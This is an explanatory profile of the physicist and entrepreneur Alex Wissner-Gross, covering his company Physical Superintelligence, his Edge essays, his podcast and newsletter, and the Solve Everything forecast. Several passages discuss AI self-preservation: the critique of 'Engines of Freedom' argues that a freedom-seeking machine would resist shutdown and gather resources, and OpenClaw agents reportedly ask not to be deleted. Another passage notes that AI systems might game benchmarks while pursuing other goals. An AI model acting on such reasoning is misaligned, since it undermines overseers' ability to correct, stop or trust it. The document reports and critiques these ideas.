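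An investor in his latest company makes a much larger claim. In *Investing in Physical Superintelligence*, Barabander, Fox and Beleuz write that the Office of the Secretary of Defense appointed him to build the country's largest AI-based command and control platform. His CV lists only much smaller government roles, as a reviewer for a state grant programme, a subject expert for a defence information centre and an observer on a Pentagon software task force. An investor's post is weak evidence for such a large role, although the CV's newest entries date from 2024, so it would not show a later appointment.

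He invests in start-ups and advises them through Reified, founded in 2019. This work accounts for most of the "more than 40" technology companies that he says he has "founded, advised, and invested in". He has founded about five, so he was an adviser or investor in nearly all the others. The phrase doesn't distinguish a company he led for years from one in which he holds a few shares. The total has grown from 27 in the biography on Y Combinator's site to more than 35 in Link Ventures' *Alex Wissner-Gross Ph.D* and then to more than 40.

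The Y Combinator version of his biography listed "combined exits of over $900 million" for the 27 companies. An exit is a sale or stock market listing, and the total includes companies he only advised, so it doesn't measure what he built or earned. His current biography omits the figure.

### Physical Superintelligence

Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, aims to automate physics research. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public good. PSI came out of stealth on September 1, 2026 with $58 million in seed funding, a start-up's first large investment. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reported that Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the climate fund that Bill Gates founded, led the round.

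The three founders are Matt Pines (chief executive), Alex Klokus (president) and Wissner-Gross (chief scientist). Pines advised the US government on new technology and ran the Bitcoin Policy Institute, and Klokus founded the technology news site Futurism.

Wissner-Gross had already announced the company to his newsletter readers. In *Physical Superintelligence*, he presented it as a way to restart the golden age of physics that produced the transistor and the laser, citing *Solve Everything*, an essay he wrote with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He disclosed at the end that he sits on PSI's board and has a financial interest in it. He didn't say how large that interest is or mention any tie to the backers he listed, including the investment firm 021T Capital. His interest is relevant whenever he predicts that AI will soon transform physics, because he stands to profit if investors and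 customers believe him.

PSI calls its AI system Emmy, after Emmy Noether, the mathematician who showed how symmetries lead to conservation laws. Pulse 2.0's *Physical Superintelligence Raises $58 Million Seed To Build AI Physics Lab* describes Emmy as a group of virtual physicists that share a reasoning system and a library of simulations. PSI says they model a physical system in detail, break a hard question into testable hypotheses, and run the tests in parallel. Pines told Semafor that Emmy has "hard verifiers", meant to catch the AI when it is confident but completely wrong.

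PSI's free software gives a better idea of what such checking might involve. *Get Physics Done* takes a research question, sets out its scope and assumptions, and draws up a plan in phases. It then assigns derivations and numerical work to specialised AI agents and checks what they return. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by one of its developers, gives three examples of these checks:

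- **Dimensions.** A formula for energy has to come out in units of energy.
- **Limiting cases.** A formula from relativity has to turn into Newton's at low speeds.
- **Symmetries.** If turning the apparatus round makes no physical difference, it mustn't change the answer.

Such checks are easy to run and catch many mistakes, but a wrong answer can pass them. For example, a formula that is too large by a factor of two still has the right units and symmetry. The final test is measurement, which is one reason PSI wants customers with real equipment.

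Barabander and colleagues, who invested in PSI, expect models built for physics to beat the general models from the largest AI companies, because PSI will collect private measurements to check its answers against. Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done* describes the company's free software as an add-on to general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. PSI's public tool therefore depends on the companies that its investors expect it to outdo, though Emmy may be built differently.

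### Data centres

PSI's first customers are data centres, where a change to one system affects the others. Scott Charter, who heads data-centre sales at PSI, gives cooling as an example in *500,000 Designs, One Physicist in the Loop* (Smith, 2026). A centre that recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop needs very little water, but it uses more electricity because it has to run more fans to get rid of the heat. Charter suggested instead treating dirty local water that nobody wants, using it in evaporative cooling towers, which need less power, and returning clean water to the community.

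Emmy is meant to find such options by searching more widely than engineers can. In Charter's example, it would screen 500,000 designs and narrow them to about 750, possibly in 14 minutes. Engineers would study those closely and offer the client three. He compared this with a team of 20 people who spend four to six months on four designs.

At that speed Emmy would have to evaluate about 600 designs a second, far too many to simulate fully, so it uses surrogate models, which are quick approximations of slower simulations. An error in a surrogate could eliminate the best design before any engineer saw it, and the later simulations of the shortlist wouldn't reveal the loss.

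Charter said that Emmy needs more "manual handholding" now than it will in six months and that a physicist will always supervise it. PSI charges no upfront fee and instead takes a share of any improvement it achieves over the customer's existing design. Its work includes a large site in Texas, where it hopes to improve the cooling and power supply before construction. All this comes from the company and its investors, and Smith thought PSI now has to support its promise with numbers.

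### The probe to Alpha Centauri

PSI's work on a space probe is easier to examine because PSI released a technical report. The mission, Fermi Explorer, is a privately funded attempt to send a 1-kilogram payload to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Scientific Computing World's *Physical Superintelligence launches AI-native physics lab* names PSI as the mission's founding technical partner. The organisers want to launch before the end of 2029 for less than $15 million.

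A small craft on that budget can't carry enough fuel to fly straight out of the Solar System at high speed, and its solar panels would soon be too far from the Sun to power an electric engine. After about a week of work, PSI's system proposed sending the craft towards the Sun first. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) describes the route. The craft takes a year and a half to leave Earth's orbit, then slows down and falls to 0.42 times Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly as close as Mercury. Over 12 years it passes the Sun repeatedly, firing its engine each time. It leaves the Solar System around 2043 at 23.64 kilometres per second, compared with 17 for Voyager 1.

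Firing near the Sun helps in two ways. The panels receive several times more light there, so they can be small. The craft is also moving faster, which makes each burst of thrust worth more. If a craft moving at speed $v$ gains a little more speed, $\Delta v$, in the same direction, the energy gained per kilogram is

$$\Delta E = v\,\Delta v + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta v)^2$$

The first term grows with the speed the craft already has. To have 23.64 kilometres per second left after escaping the Sun, a craft at Earth's distance must exceed the local escape speed by about 6.2 kilometres per second. At the planned closest approach, it must exceed it by only about 4.2. Slowing down to get there uses up part of that saving.

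Engineers have long known both effects. According to an MIT Technology Review article that Centauri Dreams quotes, the new element was a combination that the Fermi team had not considered.

The travel time of 70,000 to 75,000 years that Semafor reported is also roughly consistent with the probe's speed. At 23.64 kilometres per second, a craft would need about 55,000 years to cover the 4.37 light years between the Sun and Alpha Centauri today. The trip would take longer because the stars are moving and will be about 6 light years away when the probe arrives. Jalopnik rounds the travel time up to 80,000 years.

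The route needs a more careful review than it has had. PSI states in its 81-page report, dated July 2026, that its AI system produced the analysis from end to end under "staged independent audit", and that the work "did not undergo comprehensive human peer review". A separate analysis on the mission's website agrees almost completely with PSI's report but refers to it, so it may not be an independent check. The organisers plan to invite bids from satellite manufacturers, whose engineers will have to decide whether to build a spacecraft around PSI's trajectory and may propose a different engine or route. By the time the probe reaches another star, it will have been without power for tens of thousands of years and will be too small for anyone to track.

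## Public views on AI

### The Edge essays

Two years after the paper on causal entropic forces, Wissner-Gross applied its central idea to AI safety. The website Edge used to ask scientists and writers one question a year, and its 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people replied, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a digest by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI.

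In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, Wissner-Gross wrote that intelligent machines will think about how to make themselves freer, as intelligent people do. By this he meant increasing their future freedom of action, the range of futures an agent can still reach. For example, a robot holding a tool has more futures open to it than a robot without one because it can change its surroundings in more ways.

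He expected such machines to treat people well. Many goals require human help, so a machine would do better if it understood human feelings. He considered destructive acts unintelligent because they are hard to reverse and close off possible futures. He argued that even a selfish machine should be kind to humans, because this would raise the odds that it lives in a universe where still higher intelligences are kind to it.

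In that last argument, the machine's kindness can't change how a more powerful being already behaves, but if the two reason alike, the machine can take its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Wissner-Gross thought many supporters of animal rights already reason this way. But most people eat meat, so intelligence alone evidently doesn't lead to this conclusion.

The argument about destruction has a larger gap, because the machine's choices depend on whether an act closes off its own possible futures, and the people best able to close them off are those who can switch it off. Harming these people would remove the futures that depend on their help, but a shutdown would remove all of them. The machine therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and to gather money and computing power, which open up more futures. Wissner-Gross himself suggested in 2013 that intelligence may arise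 from an urge to control all possible futures.

Other contributors to the same collection expected this kind of trouble. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Daniel Hillis, who thought thinking machines would be "hungry for power". Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, wanted engineers to limit the resources an AI system can give to the systems it designs. A freedom-seeking machine would have good reason to want those resources.

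Wissner-Gross's essay gives a partial answer, suggesting that for safety, designers consider making machines that maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. Such a machine should accept an off switch, because turning it off is one of people's options. But people often give up options on purpose, for example by having a child or signing a long contract, and a machine built to keep their options open might interfere. It would also need a rule for cases where one person's freedom reduces another's.

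Wissner-Gross looked for rules that society might need for AI in financial trading, where software already acts faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading during a crash, and he thought these might grow into a central power to cut AIs off from the outside world. He also thought that rules requiring large traders to report to regulators might grow into licensing and registration for advanced AIs. He presented both as possibilities and did not campaign for either. A circuit breaker works because trading programs have to go through the exchange, but an AI with copies on many computers may have no single point where anyone can stop it.

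Wissner-Gross also worried about an "intelligence divide" between people and machines. Trading algorithms already dealt mainly with one another on timescales under half a second, too fast for humans to take part. He reasoned that if wealth is a measure of freedom and intelligence produces freedom, governments could narrow the divide with progressive "intelligence taxes", though he didn't explain how they would measure intelligence.

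In a second Edge essay, "Datasets Over Algorithms" (2016), he compared when some of the best-known advances in AI occurred with when the algorithms and datasets behind them first appeared. On average, the key algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the advance, and the key dataset was less than three years old. He concluded that a shortage of good data may hold AI back more than a shortage of ideas. The comparison covers only a handful of cases and can't rule out that the advances also depended on faster computers. His later forecasts also emphasized data, along with testing.

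### *Moonshots* and *The Innermost Loop*

Wissner-Gross reached a much larger audience from 2025 as a panellist on *Moonshots*, with the entrepreneurs Peter Diamandis, Salim Ismail and Dave Blundin. The four discuss the week's technology news, often for two hours, and answer listeners' questions. Diamandis, the host, introduces the show as the number one podcast in its field. Wissner-Gross says his newsletter has nearly 100,000 readers.

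The newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*, appears daily. A typical issue, *Welcome to May 4, 2026* (2026), covers about two dozen news items in six paragraphs, from data-centre spending to the world's oldest dog, and links them with lines about the Singularity. Most items get a sentence or two, so the newsletter shows what interests him more clearly than it shows his reasons.

According to StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), an automatic transcript of a podcast episode from February 13, Wissner-Gross described the Singularity as an interval whose centre is getting close and said that "baby superintelligence" already exists. He thought an AI was probably already running a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue, with a human chief executive for legal purposes, but he didn't name one.

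It is harder to tell whether he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has arrived. In May his newsletter reported, without objection, an estimate by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AI was about 80% of the way to AGI. Superintelligence is supposed to come after AGI, so this doesn't fit with what he said in February. He seems to use "superintelligence" loosely, for systems that already exceed people at some tasks.

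### AI personhood

An early February 2026 episode of *Moonshots* discussed AI personhood, the proposal that some AI systems should have legal or moral standing. The panel was reacting to OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that keeps an AI agent running day and night and lets its owner send it messages. Some of these agents were reportedly asking people not to delete them. RDCO's *Moonshots EP 227* (2026), an unsigned set of notes on the episode, records that Wissner-Gross refused to run an agent because he had moral concerns about creating something that asks to go on existing. Readers commenting on his newsletter have encouraged him to keep arguing for personhood.

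He can refuse without believing that the agents are conscious. Someone who is unsure whether a being would have interests can decline to create it, much as someone who can't promise to look after a dog can decline to get one.

The agents' requests are weak evidence of any such interests. In Video Highlight's *OpenClaw Debate*, a machine-made summary that mostly omits who said what, one panellist objects that the agents may only be reflecting the data they have absorbed. Language models learn from text in which people fear death, so they could produce a plea for survival with or without any feeling behind it. The panel also discussed the problem that agents can split and merge, which makes it unclear how many persons, or voters, a group of them would contain. One possible precedent was the corporation, which the law treats as a person but which can't vote.

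Others want to rule out legal personhood for AI altogether. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists a Financial Times article titled "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood", an Idaho bill called the AI Personhood Prohibition Act, and an Ohio bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient.

The *Moonshots* panel also raised the question of who is responsible for harm, which is one reason for caution about legal personhood. If an agent were a legal person, the company behind it might try to shift the blame to an agent that owns nothing. Wissner-Gross is concerned with what people might owe the agent. A law could address both concerns by protecting agents without making them legal persons, as cruelty laws do for animals.

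### Risk, alignment and regulation

On the February 13 episode, Diamandis asked Wissner-Gross about a safety leader who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning about the state of the world. Wissner-Gross said it had become fashionable for executives with valuable stock to leave "in a cloud of moral purity", and asked how much this one had made. On the substance, he accepted that it was reasonable to see existential or near-existential risks in AI's growing abilities. He saw this as a reason to stay, because people in the field now have the most influence they will ever have over AI's direction.

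He gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. His argument about influence is a good one for people who can change what their company does. Others may achieve more by leaving and speaking publicly, and their stock options don't affect whether their warnings are right.

His main proposal for alignment on the episode was to use benchmarks to measure what each generation of AI systems is optimising towards, since these systems increasingly write their successors' code. Good benchmarks would detect a system that drifts from its task in ways the tests cover. But they could miss one that has learned to score well while pursuing something else, which is one of alignment researchers' main worries.

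He showed much less interest in regulation than he had in 2015. When legislators in New York State proposed to halt the building of data centres, he called this over-regulation and joked that the state was generously subsidising data centres in orbit, where companies would go to escape it. He had a serious point, that a halt in one place moves the work elsewhere, but it applies less to a pause agreed on by the main AI countries, which he didn't discuss in that exchange. In his May newsletter, he reported the investor David Sacks's opinion that halting AI would amount to halting the American economy.

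### *Solve Everything*

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis published their fullest forecast, the 92-page *Solve Everything*, in February 2026. Diamandis credits most of the ideas to Wissner-Gross, the first author. They treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask what people should aim it at. On the podcast, Wissner-Gross compared superintelligence to an explosive, which does useful work only if someone shapes the charge. He and Diamandis expect that without such direction, bureaucracy and advertising will absorb most of the benefit, an outcome they call "the Muddle".

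Wissner-Gross calls a field solved when people can get more answers just by adding computing power. RDCO's notes on the essay list six levels leading to that point. The right-hand column below applies them to finding the shapes of proteins, the essay's model case.

| Level | Meaning | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nobody agrees on what the problem is | Biologists have no accepted way to check a proposed shape |
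| L1 | People can measure progress | They can compare a predicted shape with a measured one |
| L2 | Standard procedures give repeatable results | Laboratories use common methods and share their results |
| L3 | AI does about 80% of the routine work | A program predicts ordinary shapes, and specialists do the rest |
| L4 | Customers pay for results instead of hours | A drug company buys a checked structure |
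| L5 | Only computing power limits the supply | Anyone can get a structure on request |

Wissner-Gross says a doctoral student once needed five years or more to find one protein's structure, until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 solved the problem for millions of proteins almost overnight. But the breakthrough came with an earlier version. DeepMind released predicted structures for every human protein in July 2021, before AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024. DeepMind gave the predictions away, so the field largely skipped L4.

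This supports an objection that Ismail raised on the podcast. He said the levels describe what has happened in some industries but don't predict what will happen in others, and cited self-driving as an example of getting stuck. Wissner-Gross conceded that it was "only a model" but maintained that one field after another is going the same way.

To move a field up the scale, Wissner-Gross and Diamandis want people to build a "targeting system", a demanding test with a reward for passing it, before they automate the work itself. Diamandis gave the example of health care, where judging clinics by patients seen per hour will produce short visits, and judging them by how many patients are still healthy five years later would give them a better goal.

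The forecast has three phases. AI solves mathematics, software and physics in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow from 2028 to 2031, once researchers have a working computer model of a cell. Energy, climate, food and infrastructure come last, from 2032 to 2035. The essay also sets fifteen "moonshots", which include growing organs on demand, doubling the healthy human lifespan and uploading a human mind.

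### Safety and the Dark Path

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis argue that decisions made within about 18 months will set the course of AI for decades, as early typewriters set the layout of keyboards. They describe three outcomes: abundance, the Muddle and a "Dark Path". On the Dark Path, a safety incident causes a panic, governments freeze progress, and an illegal market in AI grows. None of the three is a future in which people lose control of AI. The incident matters here mainly because of the reaction to it, although anyone who fears a freeze has a strong reason to prevent the incident.

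The prologue, set partly in 2026, mocks an "old guard" still holding press conferences about "AI safety guidelines". A later chapter treats the subject more seriously and, according to RDCO, proposes public logs of AI decisions, AI systems that flag their own uncertainty, permanent funds for people who try to break these systems, and automatic switches to slow or stop them.

The switches work only if the systems let people use them, and "Engines of Freedom" gives some reason to doubt that they would. The switches also partly conflict with Wissner-Gross's views on personhood. If an agent's request not to be deleted deserves respect, an automatic kill switch needs some justification. A switch that suspends an agent and saves its state would avoid part of the conflict.

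The chapter also proposes "safety by attraction", in which public moonshots attract most of the world's computing power and talent and leave little for malicious users. RDCO asks whether abundant computing would also make attacks cheaper. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the essay's own forecast is that the cost of machine thinking will fall towards the price of electricity, and attackers could then easily afford the computing they need.

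### Objections and results so far

Steven Boykey Sidley reviewed the essay in Daily Friend, a South African opinion site. He was sceptical at first but decided to welcome its optimism "just for today". He reported that the essay had drawn both praise and derision, and that critics accuse the wider movement of magical thinking. Sidley thought all fifteen moonshots were possible in principle, but left open how soon they would come and who would benefit.

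On the podcast, Ismail objected that regulation, incentives and existing power structures now cause much of the world's scarcity, so more intelligence won't remove it by itself. He also called the inevitability of superintelligence a philosophical claim and said it weakened the paper. Wissner-Gross agreed that distribution matters, but suggested that producing more may be easier than redistributing what exists.

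Some general criticisms of AI optimism also apply to the biology phase. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AlphaFold had a huge set of clean data, a well-defined output and existing tools for checking its answers. Cancer has no equivalent data bank, and a cure could take many forms. Wissner-Gross's 2016 essay on datasets made a similar point about the timing of AI advances. He could reply that *Solve Everything* calls for building the missing data and tests, but that takes time. By Diamandis's own standard, it would take until 2036 to show that a treatment introduced in 2031 had kept its patients healthy.

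The drug-discovery entrepreneur Jack Scannell raises a different problem in Lubroth's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, although the drugs presumably worked in the animals and cells used to test them. Drug companies therefore already have targets, but meeting them doesn't predict well enough whether a drug will work in patients. Faster AI could make this worse by finding many more drugs that work only in mice. The essay warns against "teaching to the test", but that warning doesn't provide a better test.

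In February, Wissner-Gross said that AI was about to solve mathematics in bulk, and that mathematics would be solved first because computers can verify the answers. His newsletter issue *Welcome to May 4, 2026* reported that an AI agent built by Harmonic was solving recently posed research problems, and that leading number theorists had called its proofs correct and elegant. That result gave his forecast some early support, but it alone doesn't show that mathematics meets his definition of solved, under which more computing power reliably brings more answers.

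Progress will probably be slower in fields where answers are harder to check. This is partly true of physics, where the final test is an experiment, yet the essay gives AI only until the end of 2027 to solve it. Wissner-Gross disclosed on the podcast that Physical Superintelligence, which has the same goal, was a "portfolio company" of his. That understates his role as a founder and the company's chief scientist.
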